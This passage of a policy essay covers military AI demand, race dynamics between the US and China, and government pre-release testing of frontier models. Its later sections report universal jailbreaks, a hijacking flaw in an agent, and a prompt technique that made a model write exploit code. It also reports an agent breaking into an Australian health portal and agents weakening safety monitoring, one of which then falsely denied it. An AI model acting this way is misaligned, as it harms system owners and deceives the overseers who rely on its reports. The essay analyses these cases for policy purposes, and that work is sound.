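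A developer can also have influence by refusing in public. The attention to Anthropic's refusal probably strengthened the protests that led OpenAI to add its surveillance clause, so Anthropic may have improved OpenAI's contract. Developers could achieve more by refusing together, but an agreement among competitors about terms of sale might break competition law, and any one of them could gain by leaving it.

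Congress could solve the problem by writing the limits into law. No developer would then lose a contract for keeping to them, and elected representatives would decide, as the government's supporters want. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes one proposal from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would guarantee a human operator at least five seconds to consider an AI weapon's proposed action, because an operator with less time may approve whatever the machine suggests. In late April, Axios judged that Congress was far from passing any such safeguards.

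## Whether state demand intensifies the race between countries

The US government could set limits for every firm that competes for Pentagon contracts, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China. If each country's military buys AI because the other's does, both countries may have less time for safety than either wanted. This pressure on rivals to cut precautions, because whoever moves first gains most, is called race dynamics. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race to build AI far beyond human ability would probably shorten the time for alignment work, hinder cooperation on safety, and encourage secrecy.

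State demand could drive a race between countries, but it could also give one country a long enough lead to be careful. A simple mathematical model helps show when each is likely.

### How a race makes the winner careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

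Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the follower lets the leader win with safety s, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, it must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, and it can then expect about s − d. Overtaking therefore pays when

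s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

If the leader takes more precautions than d/e, the follower gains by cutting its own safety to get ahead, and the leader then has to cut too. The leader can stop worrying about this only at

s = d/e,

or at complete safety if d is at least as large as e. It has no reason to go lower, because it already wins.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity to 0.25 doubles the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. Halving the lead to 0.1 instead, with enmity still at 0.5, raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent.

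The teams cut precautions only because neither can trust the other to keep them, and both do badly as a result. In the 60 per cent case, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both could commit to complete safety, the leader would still win, but its payoff would be 1 and the follower's would be 0.5.

### What a government changes

Military demand is likely to raise the enmity between countries (e). A company that sells chatbots loses money when a competitor does better, but an official who expects AI to decide wars may see a rival's success as a threat to the country's survival. Government support can also increase the leading country's lead (d), if it helps that country's developers more than the other government helps its own. The chance of disaster falls only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity. The table starts from a lead of 0.2 and enmity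 of 0.25, and all the changes it shows are invented.

| Effect of state demand | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state demand | 0.2 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Lead grows by a quarter | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Lead grows by half, enmity doubles | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Lead and enmity both double | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Rival matches the support, enmity doubles | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% |

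State demand could therefore either ease the race or intensify it. The Pentagon's frontier contracts seem more likely to intensify it. They are too small to speed up American developers noticeably, so they can hardly widen the American lead, but the talk of wartime speed that accompanies them can still raise enmity.

Export controls have a better chance of changing d. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, partly because it fears the chips would help the Chinese military (Bego, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Chatham House, 2026). If the controls work, they widen the American lead. Beijing also learns from the controls that Washington regards Chinese progress as a danger, which may raise e on both sides.

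Speed can reduce safety even if nobody deliberately drops a precaution. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that researchers use today's AI systems to work out how to make the next ones safe. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as much time to learn from each generation before a stronger one arrives. Defenders of racing can reply that the leader may slow down near the end and use its lead to work on safety. In the model of Armstrong et al., this works fully only if the lead, d, is at least as large as the enmity between the racers, e, so it is hardest between bitter enemies.

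### When a longer lead is more dangerous

In that model, a longer lead never makes the race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a less comforting result by modeling the race over time. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and in each period each state can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and a clear gap is safer than a tie.

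But if hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it may gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand, because it expects to lose otherwise. The leader may then deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard caught up, it would be more careful, because it could get the same performance from technology it understood better. China may well be such a laggard, given its strong AI industry and poor relations with the United States. If so, American state support for AI that widens the gap a little could make the race more dangerous, although a much wider gap might lead China to give up.

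Stafford and colleagues found that more enmity between states either raised the risk or left it unchanged. They suggest that reducing enmity may do more good than trying to change who is ahead. They also found that a partial improvement in safety can backfire by leading states to deploy technology they would otherwise not have used. A government that pays for safety research on a weapon could have this effect if the research makes the weapon safe enough that officials want to deploy it, but still likely to fail badly.

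### What rivals know about each other

A government that treats AI as a military matter will spy on its rival's progress and hide its own. Armstrong and his colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. Teams that discover they are nearly level have the most to gain from skimping on safety. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

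This result depends on the better team always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. The chance that a state wins becomes

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−decisiveness × its lead in score)),

where decisiveness measures how reliably a better score brings victory. With a lead in score of 0.1, a state wins about 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 99 per cent if it is 50. When luck plays a large part, cutting precautions buys little, so states mostly keep them. Knowledge of the rival then tends to help, because states that find they are far apart compete less. In the example that the three authors plot, with enmity of 0.9, open knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6.

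Nobody knows how decisive winning a race to powerful AI would be, but some leaders have talked as if it would be extremely decisive. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". An official who believes this has a reason to accept great risks for a small lead, even if the belief is false.

False beliefs about the rival can be just as harmful. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. In response, the United States built its own as fast as it could. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. US military demand kept growing even after that discovery, and by 1965 the country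 had more than 1,000.

The percentages from these models are not forecasts. Nobody can measure s or e for a real country, and adding a unit of safety need not reduce speed by exactly one unit. In Armstrong's model each team is a single decision-maker with a fixed capability, whereas a country contains several developers, and government spending is partly meant to change their capability. The teams also understand the danger perfectly. Officials who doubt that AI could cause a disaster would take fewer precautions than the model predicts, even with little enmity. Perhaps the largest gap is that both static models have one winner and one finishing line, while militaries mostly adopt AI gradually.

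### What the Chinese military buys

The best public evidence on Chinese military demand comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It collects 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, awarded in 2023 and 2024. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work.

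The Chinese contracts were small, averaging about $256,000 across the 2,090 notices that gave a value, for a total of $535.5 million. By comparison, the Pentagon's four frontier contracts have a combined ceiling of $800 million, though it committed far less at signing. Chinese purchases grew moderately. Between May and December, the months with data for both years, the number of notices rose 20 per cent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, and their total value rose 12.5 per cent.

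Many of the sellers were fairly new to defence. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies reporting no state ownership, and two-thirds of these were founded after 2010. State-owned firms still won larger contracts, averaging about $747,000 compared with $170,000 for the newer suppliers. China's government therefore seems to have had some success in making defence suppliers compete, which is also one of the Pentagon's aims.

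These figures can't show that China spends less than the United States on military AI. They leave out everything secret, and the researchers don't claim the published contracts are typical. "AI-related" also covers drones, translation software, sensors and virtual reality, so the total is a very poor measure of demand for frontier models. Analysts who estimate China's whole effort from such notices could overestimate or underestimate it as badly as the Air Force misjudged Soviet missiles.

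A later CSET study, *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. Many were for software to help officers make decisions, from predicting political unrest to choosing targets. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

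### How each side cites the other

Many of the PLA's requests targeted American strengths. It repeatedly asked for ways to find US ships and submarines and to counter US satellites. President Xi has told the PLA to speed up its adoption of AI, and Chinese leaders see the technology as a way to match and then overtake the American military.

American officials reason similarly, as Hegseth's January memo and the warning about "unilateral disarmament" show. Outside researchers can add to the pressure. Probasco and colleagues conclude that China's rapid purchasing "should further motivate" American leaders to reform their own purchasing and create conditions for quick experiments and responsible adoption. An analyst in Beijing could read Hegseth's 30-day rule and make the same recommendation to the PLA. Each recommendation could make sense for its own country, but together they could leave both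 countries less time for testing.

The Pentagon's recent purchases can have caused at most part of China's military demand for AI. The Chinese contracts and requests come from 2023 and 2024, before the frontier contracts of July 2025 and the memo of January 2026, and military-civil fusion goes back to 2007. The PLA also hopes that AI will make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officers, so it would probably want AI even if the Pentagon bought none. American forces seem to influence which tools China buys more than whether it buys them. The CSET data stop too early to show whether China has sped up since 2024 in response to the new American policies.

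### More countries in the race

State demand can also bring in new competitors. Bego expects defence spending to help smaller countries build AI industries, as Cold War contracts helped Silicon Valley. A military customer gives a young company income, and clusters of defence firms attract skilled workers and investors who later turn to civilian products.

Governments and investors already put considerable money into defence technology. By one estimate, American and European defence technology start-ups raised $7.7 billion of venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier, and put a growing share of it into new technology. Venture investment in European AI with both civilian and military uses rose by around 80 per cent in a year, from a low base. American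 investment in defence technology is still about three times that of all the European NATO countries together.

War and the threat of war have also given some countries an advantage. Ukraine can test drones and software at the front and improve them quickly, and it now sells that knowledge abroad. Many Israeli engineers served in the armed forces, and one ranking puts Israel's AI industry seventh in the world, although the country ranks 97th in population. South Korea has long drawn its large companies into military production because of the threat from North Korea, and it has become an important arms exporter.

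Bego also describes how distrust could intensify the race. As American AI companies work more closely with the Pentagon, other governments worry about depending on them and look for "sovereign" AI, meaning systems they control themselves. American military demand may therefore create new rivals for American companies. Bego acknowledges that this prediction is speculative.

More competitors would usually make the race in Armstrong's model more dangerous, because the runner-up is then likely to be closer to the leader. If every team knows the others' capabilities, those capabilities vary between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams, 75 per cent with three and 83 per cent with five. (Merging teams has the opposite effect, which is part of the case for a single national project.)

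A country with a defence AI industry isn't necessarily another team in the race, though. The large American technology companies spent over $300 billion in 2025 on data centres and other infrastructure. A drone maker in Munich or Kyiv isn't trying to match that, so new defence money for such companies probably does little to hasten the first dangerous frontier capability (C). It does increase the number of militaries that put AI into weapons, and any of them could cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when the outcome depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes less care.

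### An arms race or a race to adopt?

Paul Scharre argues that countries compete mainly to put AI to use. If he is right, their competition differs from the usual arms race, in which two rivals build up weapons unusually fast because each fears the other's arsenal. Rivals competing to adopt AI can get similar technology, often from civilian companies, and the advantage goes to the country whose forces use it best.

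For AI software, the evidence mostly supports Scharre. China's published purchases were small and experimental, and their value was growing by about an eighth a year. The Pentagon's frontier contracts and deployment targets are also mostly for using existing models. Bego similarly distinguishes the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. She argues that China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two than in the first.

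Drones may be different. If Congress funds the huge increase that the Pentagon wants for its autonomous warfare group, that would be the kind of growth people usually mean by an arms race. Some Chinese requests also fit the older pattern, in which one side buys a sensor because the other has a submarine. Scharre's description therefore seems right for general-purpose models but could soon be wrong for the machines that carry them.

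A race to adopt AI creates little pressure to bring C forward but a lot of pressure to shorten L, the lag between C and high-stakes use. That lag is valuable because the riskiest time comes just after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely, as Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in a 2018 study quoted by Stafford and colleagues. An army that fields each model within a month of its release may spend much of its time in that early period.

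Countries may be less reckless in a race to adopt AI than in a race with a clear end point. An army that gets a planning tool six months late can still catch up, so it has less reason to gamble. It also gains nothing from software that its soldiers can't trust. But because a race to adopt has no end point, the leader never reaches a stage where it can stop and use its lead to work on safety. Governments can also count users and delivery times much more easily than mistakes avoided, so they may compete on speed and number of users rather than on reliability.

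### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have also begun to talk about the risks. President Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026 and urged that AI stay "under human control", while President Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). They still agreed on two modest steps, which both governments put in writing.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical US and Chinese texts, which set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round due by November. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said the leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump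 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks (2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) adds that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that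 China's account mentions human control of AI in general.

| What the two sides are said to have agreed | Form it took |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Written by both governments, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Written by both governments, September |
| Human control of AI in general | In China's account of the Shenzhen talks |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's spoken remarks |
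| Humans involved in all military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |

If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, an official could use the incident channel to call Beijing before anyone there mistook the break-in for an attack. That would reduce the harm from a failure, but it wouldn't give either country's engineers more time to prevent one. The dialogue might also reduce enmity, which would make the race safer according to all three models, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to take more precautions.

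The Shenzhen understanding is bolder but much less firm. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each decision or that an officer approves whatever the software proposes, and Bessent did not define a "major" action. Each country would also find it very hard to check the other's compliance, because a drone with a human operator can look exactly like one without. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House recorded that statement in writing.

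The understanding would not slow frontier development even if both sides kept to it. Bessent stressed that it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and Washington was tightening its ban on Chinese companies at about the same time. The understanding would affect the later stage, when militaries decide what to entrust to AI. Probasco and colleagues, writing before the talks, thought binding commitments unlikely but hoped that discussion could produce minimum technical standards for software that advises commanders.

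The Pentagon's rewrite of its directive on autonomous weapons will be an early sign of whether the United States intends to follow the understanding. The 2023 version doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Taken literally, Bessent's description of the understanding is stricter, so the Pentagon would have to tighten the directive to comply.

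## Government testing before release as a safety measure

The US government can test American models before release without an agreement with China. Pre-release testing is the most developed plan for using the state's interest in frontier AI to improve safety. It can delay a model's release and help the developer prepare adequate safeguards sooner (date M), but it can't undo a dangerous capability that someone has already built (date C).

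One argument for government testing before release is that only governments can build certain secret information into a test. A developer can hire biologists and hackers, but it can't legally learn how a warhead is designed, which steps a foreign weapons programme has failed to master, or which spies are trying to steal its model weights. Officials know some of this and aren't allowed to publish it. They can also run the same tests on every developer's unreleased models, which rivals rarely show each other.

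A government can also make it easier for companies to delay a release. A company that holds back a model when its competitors don't may lose customers to them, as the two-firm example showed for military contracts. If officials ask every developer at the same level for the same delay, none of them loses its competitive position. This works only if officials treat rivals alike and are willing to ask for a delay even when their own agencies want the model.

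### A classifier for nuclear questions

The clearest case of a state supplying knowledge a company lacked is a project by Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads. NNSA began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. They then built a classifier, an automated filter that assesses whether a conversation is heading towards nuclear weapons development. Anthropic described the work in August 2025.

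Because NNSA could not release weapons secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish work on a weapon from ordinary questions about reactors, medicine or arms control. It kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's engineers to use it. The engineers built the filter from the list and tested it on several hundred artificial prompts.

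The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. When Anthropic ran it on some of Claude's real traffic, it flagged prompts from the company's testers, who did not know it was running. It also flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which a further review had to clear.

Those false alarms matter because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and that the filter wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of ten million conversations, it would flag about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A perfect score on a few hundred artificial prompts can't rule out a false-alarm rate that high. For example, making no mistakes on 150 harmless prompts is statistically consistent with a true false-alarm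 rate of 2 per cent.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist, argued in *Wired* in October 2025 that if Claude had never learned sensitive nuclear material, NNSA's failure to extract any would be weak evidence that its questions were thorough. This is a fair criticism of the earlier testing, but it applies less to the classifier, which has to recognise a user's intention whether or not the model could help. The project did not delay any release, and it shows that officials can contribute when they have specific knowledge and the company is willing to use it.

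### The testing institutes in Washington and London

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, has done most American testing of unreleased models. President Biden's administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and President Trump's renamed it in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that wants such testing to stay voluntary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

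CAISI's work has led to at least one important fix. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product before launch but found the flaws in the released version, so this was a success for continued testing rather than for pre-release testing.

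The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also dates from 2023 and also depends on developers' consent. It has no power to stop a release, but it publishes a good deal. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported finding a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Outsiders could learn from these findings that safeguards were improving but that none was secure.

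### How Claude Mythos Preview changed American policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair their own software first. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of software flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain gain in its ability to find them.

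Anthropic chose to extend the time between C and wide use by restricting the release before any government rule required it. The restricted release also alarmed officials, and by early May the White House was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

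President Trump was due to sign an order on pre-release testing on 21 May but called off the ceremony. The draft would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the postponement to objections from industry, including from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes Trump as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead in AI. He signed a revised version on 2 June. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), it gave the Commerce Department a role that it did not have in the draft. Fear of losing a race had thus shortened the safety check from 90 days to 30.

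### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a sequence of four steps.

| Step | Who acts | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Write classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA, consulting others | How high the threshold is |
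| Designate models above it as "covered frontier models" | The NSA's director, after consultation | Whether anyone can challenge the decision |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model | The developer, if it agrees | Whether the developer waits for the results |
| Choose the trusted partners | The developer and the government | Who qualifies |

The order places the 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, although many news reports described them as a period before public release. Those partners may have the model for some time before the public does, so the full interval between a model's completion and its general release could be much longer than a month.

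Thirty days is also a maximum for early access and not a required delay. Suppose a developer gives the government access *g* days before the planned release, testing takes *t* days and repairs take *r*. If the developer waits for both, the release slips by

t + r − g days,

or not at all if the result is zero or less. With 20 days of testing and 20 of repairs, a 30-day window means a delay of ten days, and the 90-day window in the draft would have meant none. A shorter window speeds up a release only when the developer doesn't wait for the repairs, or when no repairs are necessary and the longer window would have left a finished model idle.

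The order covers models only because of their cyber abilities. It would not cover a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, or that deceived its own developer, unless the model was also good at hacking. The definition also leaves out nuclear risk, where government knowledge has so far been most useful. The NSPM-11 memorandum separately requires agencies to test the models they use.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing them. Just Security points out that the president could not have created such a requirement without statutory authority. Ten days after the order was signed, the government used a different law to take a model off the market.

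### The releases of June and July 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. The US government and the British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The testers did not find a universal jailbreak.

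Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order also covered the company's foreign employees, some of whom might have been able to help fix the problem.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. No government test is known to have found this technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique revealed nothing special, because every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including small, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but other companies could check its claim by running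 the same prompts.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also refuses more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that good, the case for the suspension must have been based on something other than its tests.

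One official gave Axios such a reason, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and wanted Fable locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. This is a sensible use of a delay, because defenders who repair their systems before attackers get a new tool are bringing M forward. But the government has not published evidence that it had finished the hardening when it lifted the controls 18 days later.

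OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only about 20 approved companies. It had shown the model to officials for about a month and expected to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied and said that such a process should not become the "long-term default". CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the general release followed on 9 July (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

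| Model | What the government did | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Tested safeguards before launch, then imposed export controls | Unavailable from 12 June to 1 July, then back with a new classifier |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Imposed the same controls | Unavailable until the government approved a set of US organisations on 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch and tested further | General release 13 days after the limited one |

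Governments have delayed releases by two or three weeks. It is less clear whether their tests improved the models. Fable's safeguards changed because of a private company's discovery, and neither CAISI nor OpenAI has said that the extra tests of GPT-5.6 found anything that needed fixing. No publicly known American government test has by itself found a danger that stopped a launch.

The argument for testing requires equal treatment, and the two delays came close to it, since the companies' leading models were held up for similar periods in the same few weeks. This seems to have been partly luck. Transformer called the action against Fable arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and suspected that the government's quarrel with Anthropic might have played a part. Chinese developers, however, were not delayed. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns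 that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad, though a two-week delay seems too short to have much of either effect.

Few observers believed a White House official who said that OpenAI had not needed approval: "No such permission is required or granted". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only because it knew what had just happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is closer to the administration's politics, also describes the result as preapproval. The threat of similar treatment probably makes developers more willing to hand over models. It may also make them and their partners less willing to report weaknesses, if reporting a minor jailbreak can lead to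 hundreds of millions of people losing access to a product.

### When the tester is also a customer

Unlike a drug regulator, an American official who delays a model may work for an agency that wants to use it. The NSA's director decides which models the order covers. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, breaks into foreign networks for intelligence, and had reportedly begun using Mythos in the spring. The order also directs officials to help agencies get access to covered models for cyber defence.

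Because of this conflict, an agency that badly wants a model may overlook its faults. It may also want everybody else to wait a long time, so that it can use the model before its adversaries have studied the model or repaired the flaws the model finds. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days, but leaves them to be set in the framework.

The government has already shown some interest in keeping access for itself. Around the beginning of May, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports two reasons: national security, and doubt about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second is a customer's worry about service. The objection would have kept a defensive tool from organisations that might have used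 it to repair their software. It did not last long, since Anthropic expanded the programme to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries early in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

The NSA has faced this choice before. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the agency had gathered intelligence for more than five years with a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and told Microsoft about the flaw only when it feared that somebody had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix, but many computers still lacked it when attackers used the stolen tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. With a model like Mythos, the agency could face thousands of such choices. The order creates a Treasury-led clearing house to coordinate fixes, but the NSA helps to run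 it.

There is still a case for involving the NSA, because it employs some of the best hackers in the country and a tester who has never attacked a real network may not recognise a dangerous ability. The obvious compromise is for the NSA to help write the tests while an agency that doesn't use the models interprets the results. CAISI could be that agency, but policy has moved the other way. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes reports that officials wanted the traditional security agencies to handle AI security. Companies also have a conflict of interest. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, found them pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing while working with the White House on safety measures.

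Britain's arrangement reduces the conflict of interest without removing it. The AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry rather than an intelligence agency, but that ministry has also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and wants public services to use their models.

### Rules that outsiders cannot read

The agencies had until 1 August to write the tests and the framework for access. The White House said they had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August. Companies that were not invited did not learn the rules, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found smaller developers unhappy about this. Developers that don't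 know the threshold can't tell whether their next model will cross it.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that nobody outside the process knew who could become a trusted partner, or whether allied governments were eligible. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

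It is reasonable to keep the tests themselves secret, because a published test of hacking ability could teach attackers something, and developers could train their models to do well on it. These reasons don't apply to rules about who may see a model, how long officials may keep it, or how a developer can appeal, and they don't explain why the letter that shut down Fable gave Anthropic no details of the problem it was supposed to fix. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* complains that most staff at AI laboratories have no security clearance, so secrecy may keep the rules from the people there who need them.

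Secrecy can hide failures in government testing. Suppose the government tests a model, the developer releases it, and criminals then use it to shut down a hospital. The testers may have missed the model's ability to do this, found it and been overruled, or never looked for it. Each failure needs a different remedy, but without a published record the public can't tell which one occurred. Days after Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the agencies put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Without revealing its test questions, the government could publish how many models it tested, for how long, and how often it asked for changes.

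### Incidents that governments heard about late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not find out until September, so for about three months officials could not check what the agent had reached, look for similar break-ins or warn other agencies. *Information Age* reports that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

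By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*. Four days later it described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the cases, and companies that publish nothing may have had just as many. But CAISI was examining GPT-5.6 in June and early July, when most of the 19 incidents were weeks old. If OpenAI had not told CAISI's testers about those incidents, the testers lacked some of the best available evidence about how its agents behave in practice.

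Better tests before release could not have replaced those reports. Suppose an agent breaks into someone else's system once in every 100,000 long tasks. A government test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 1 per cent chance of including even one such break-in. After release, at a million tasks a day, there would be about ten a day. Rare misbehaviour therefore shows up mostly in use, and a government learns of it only if the developer notices and reports it.

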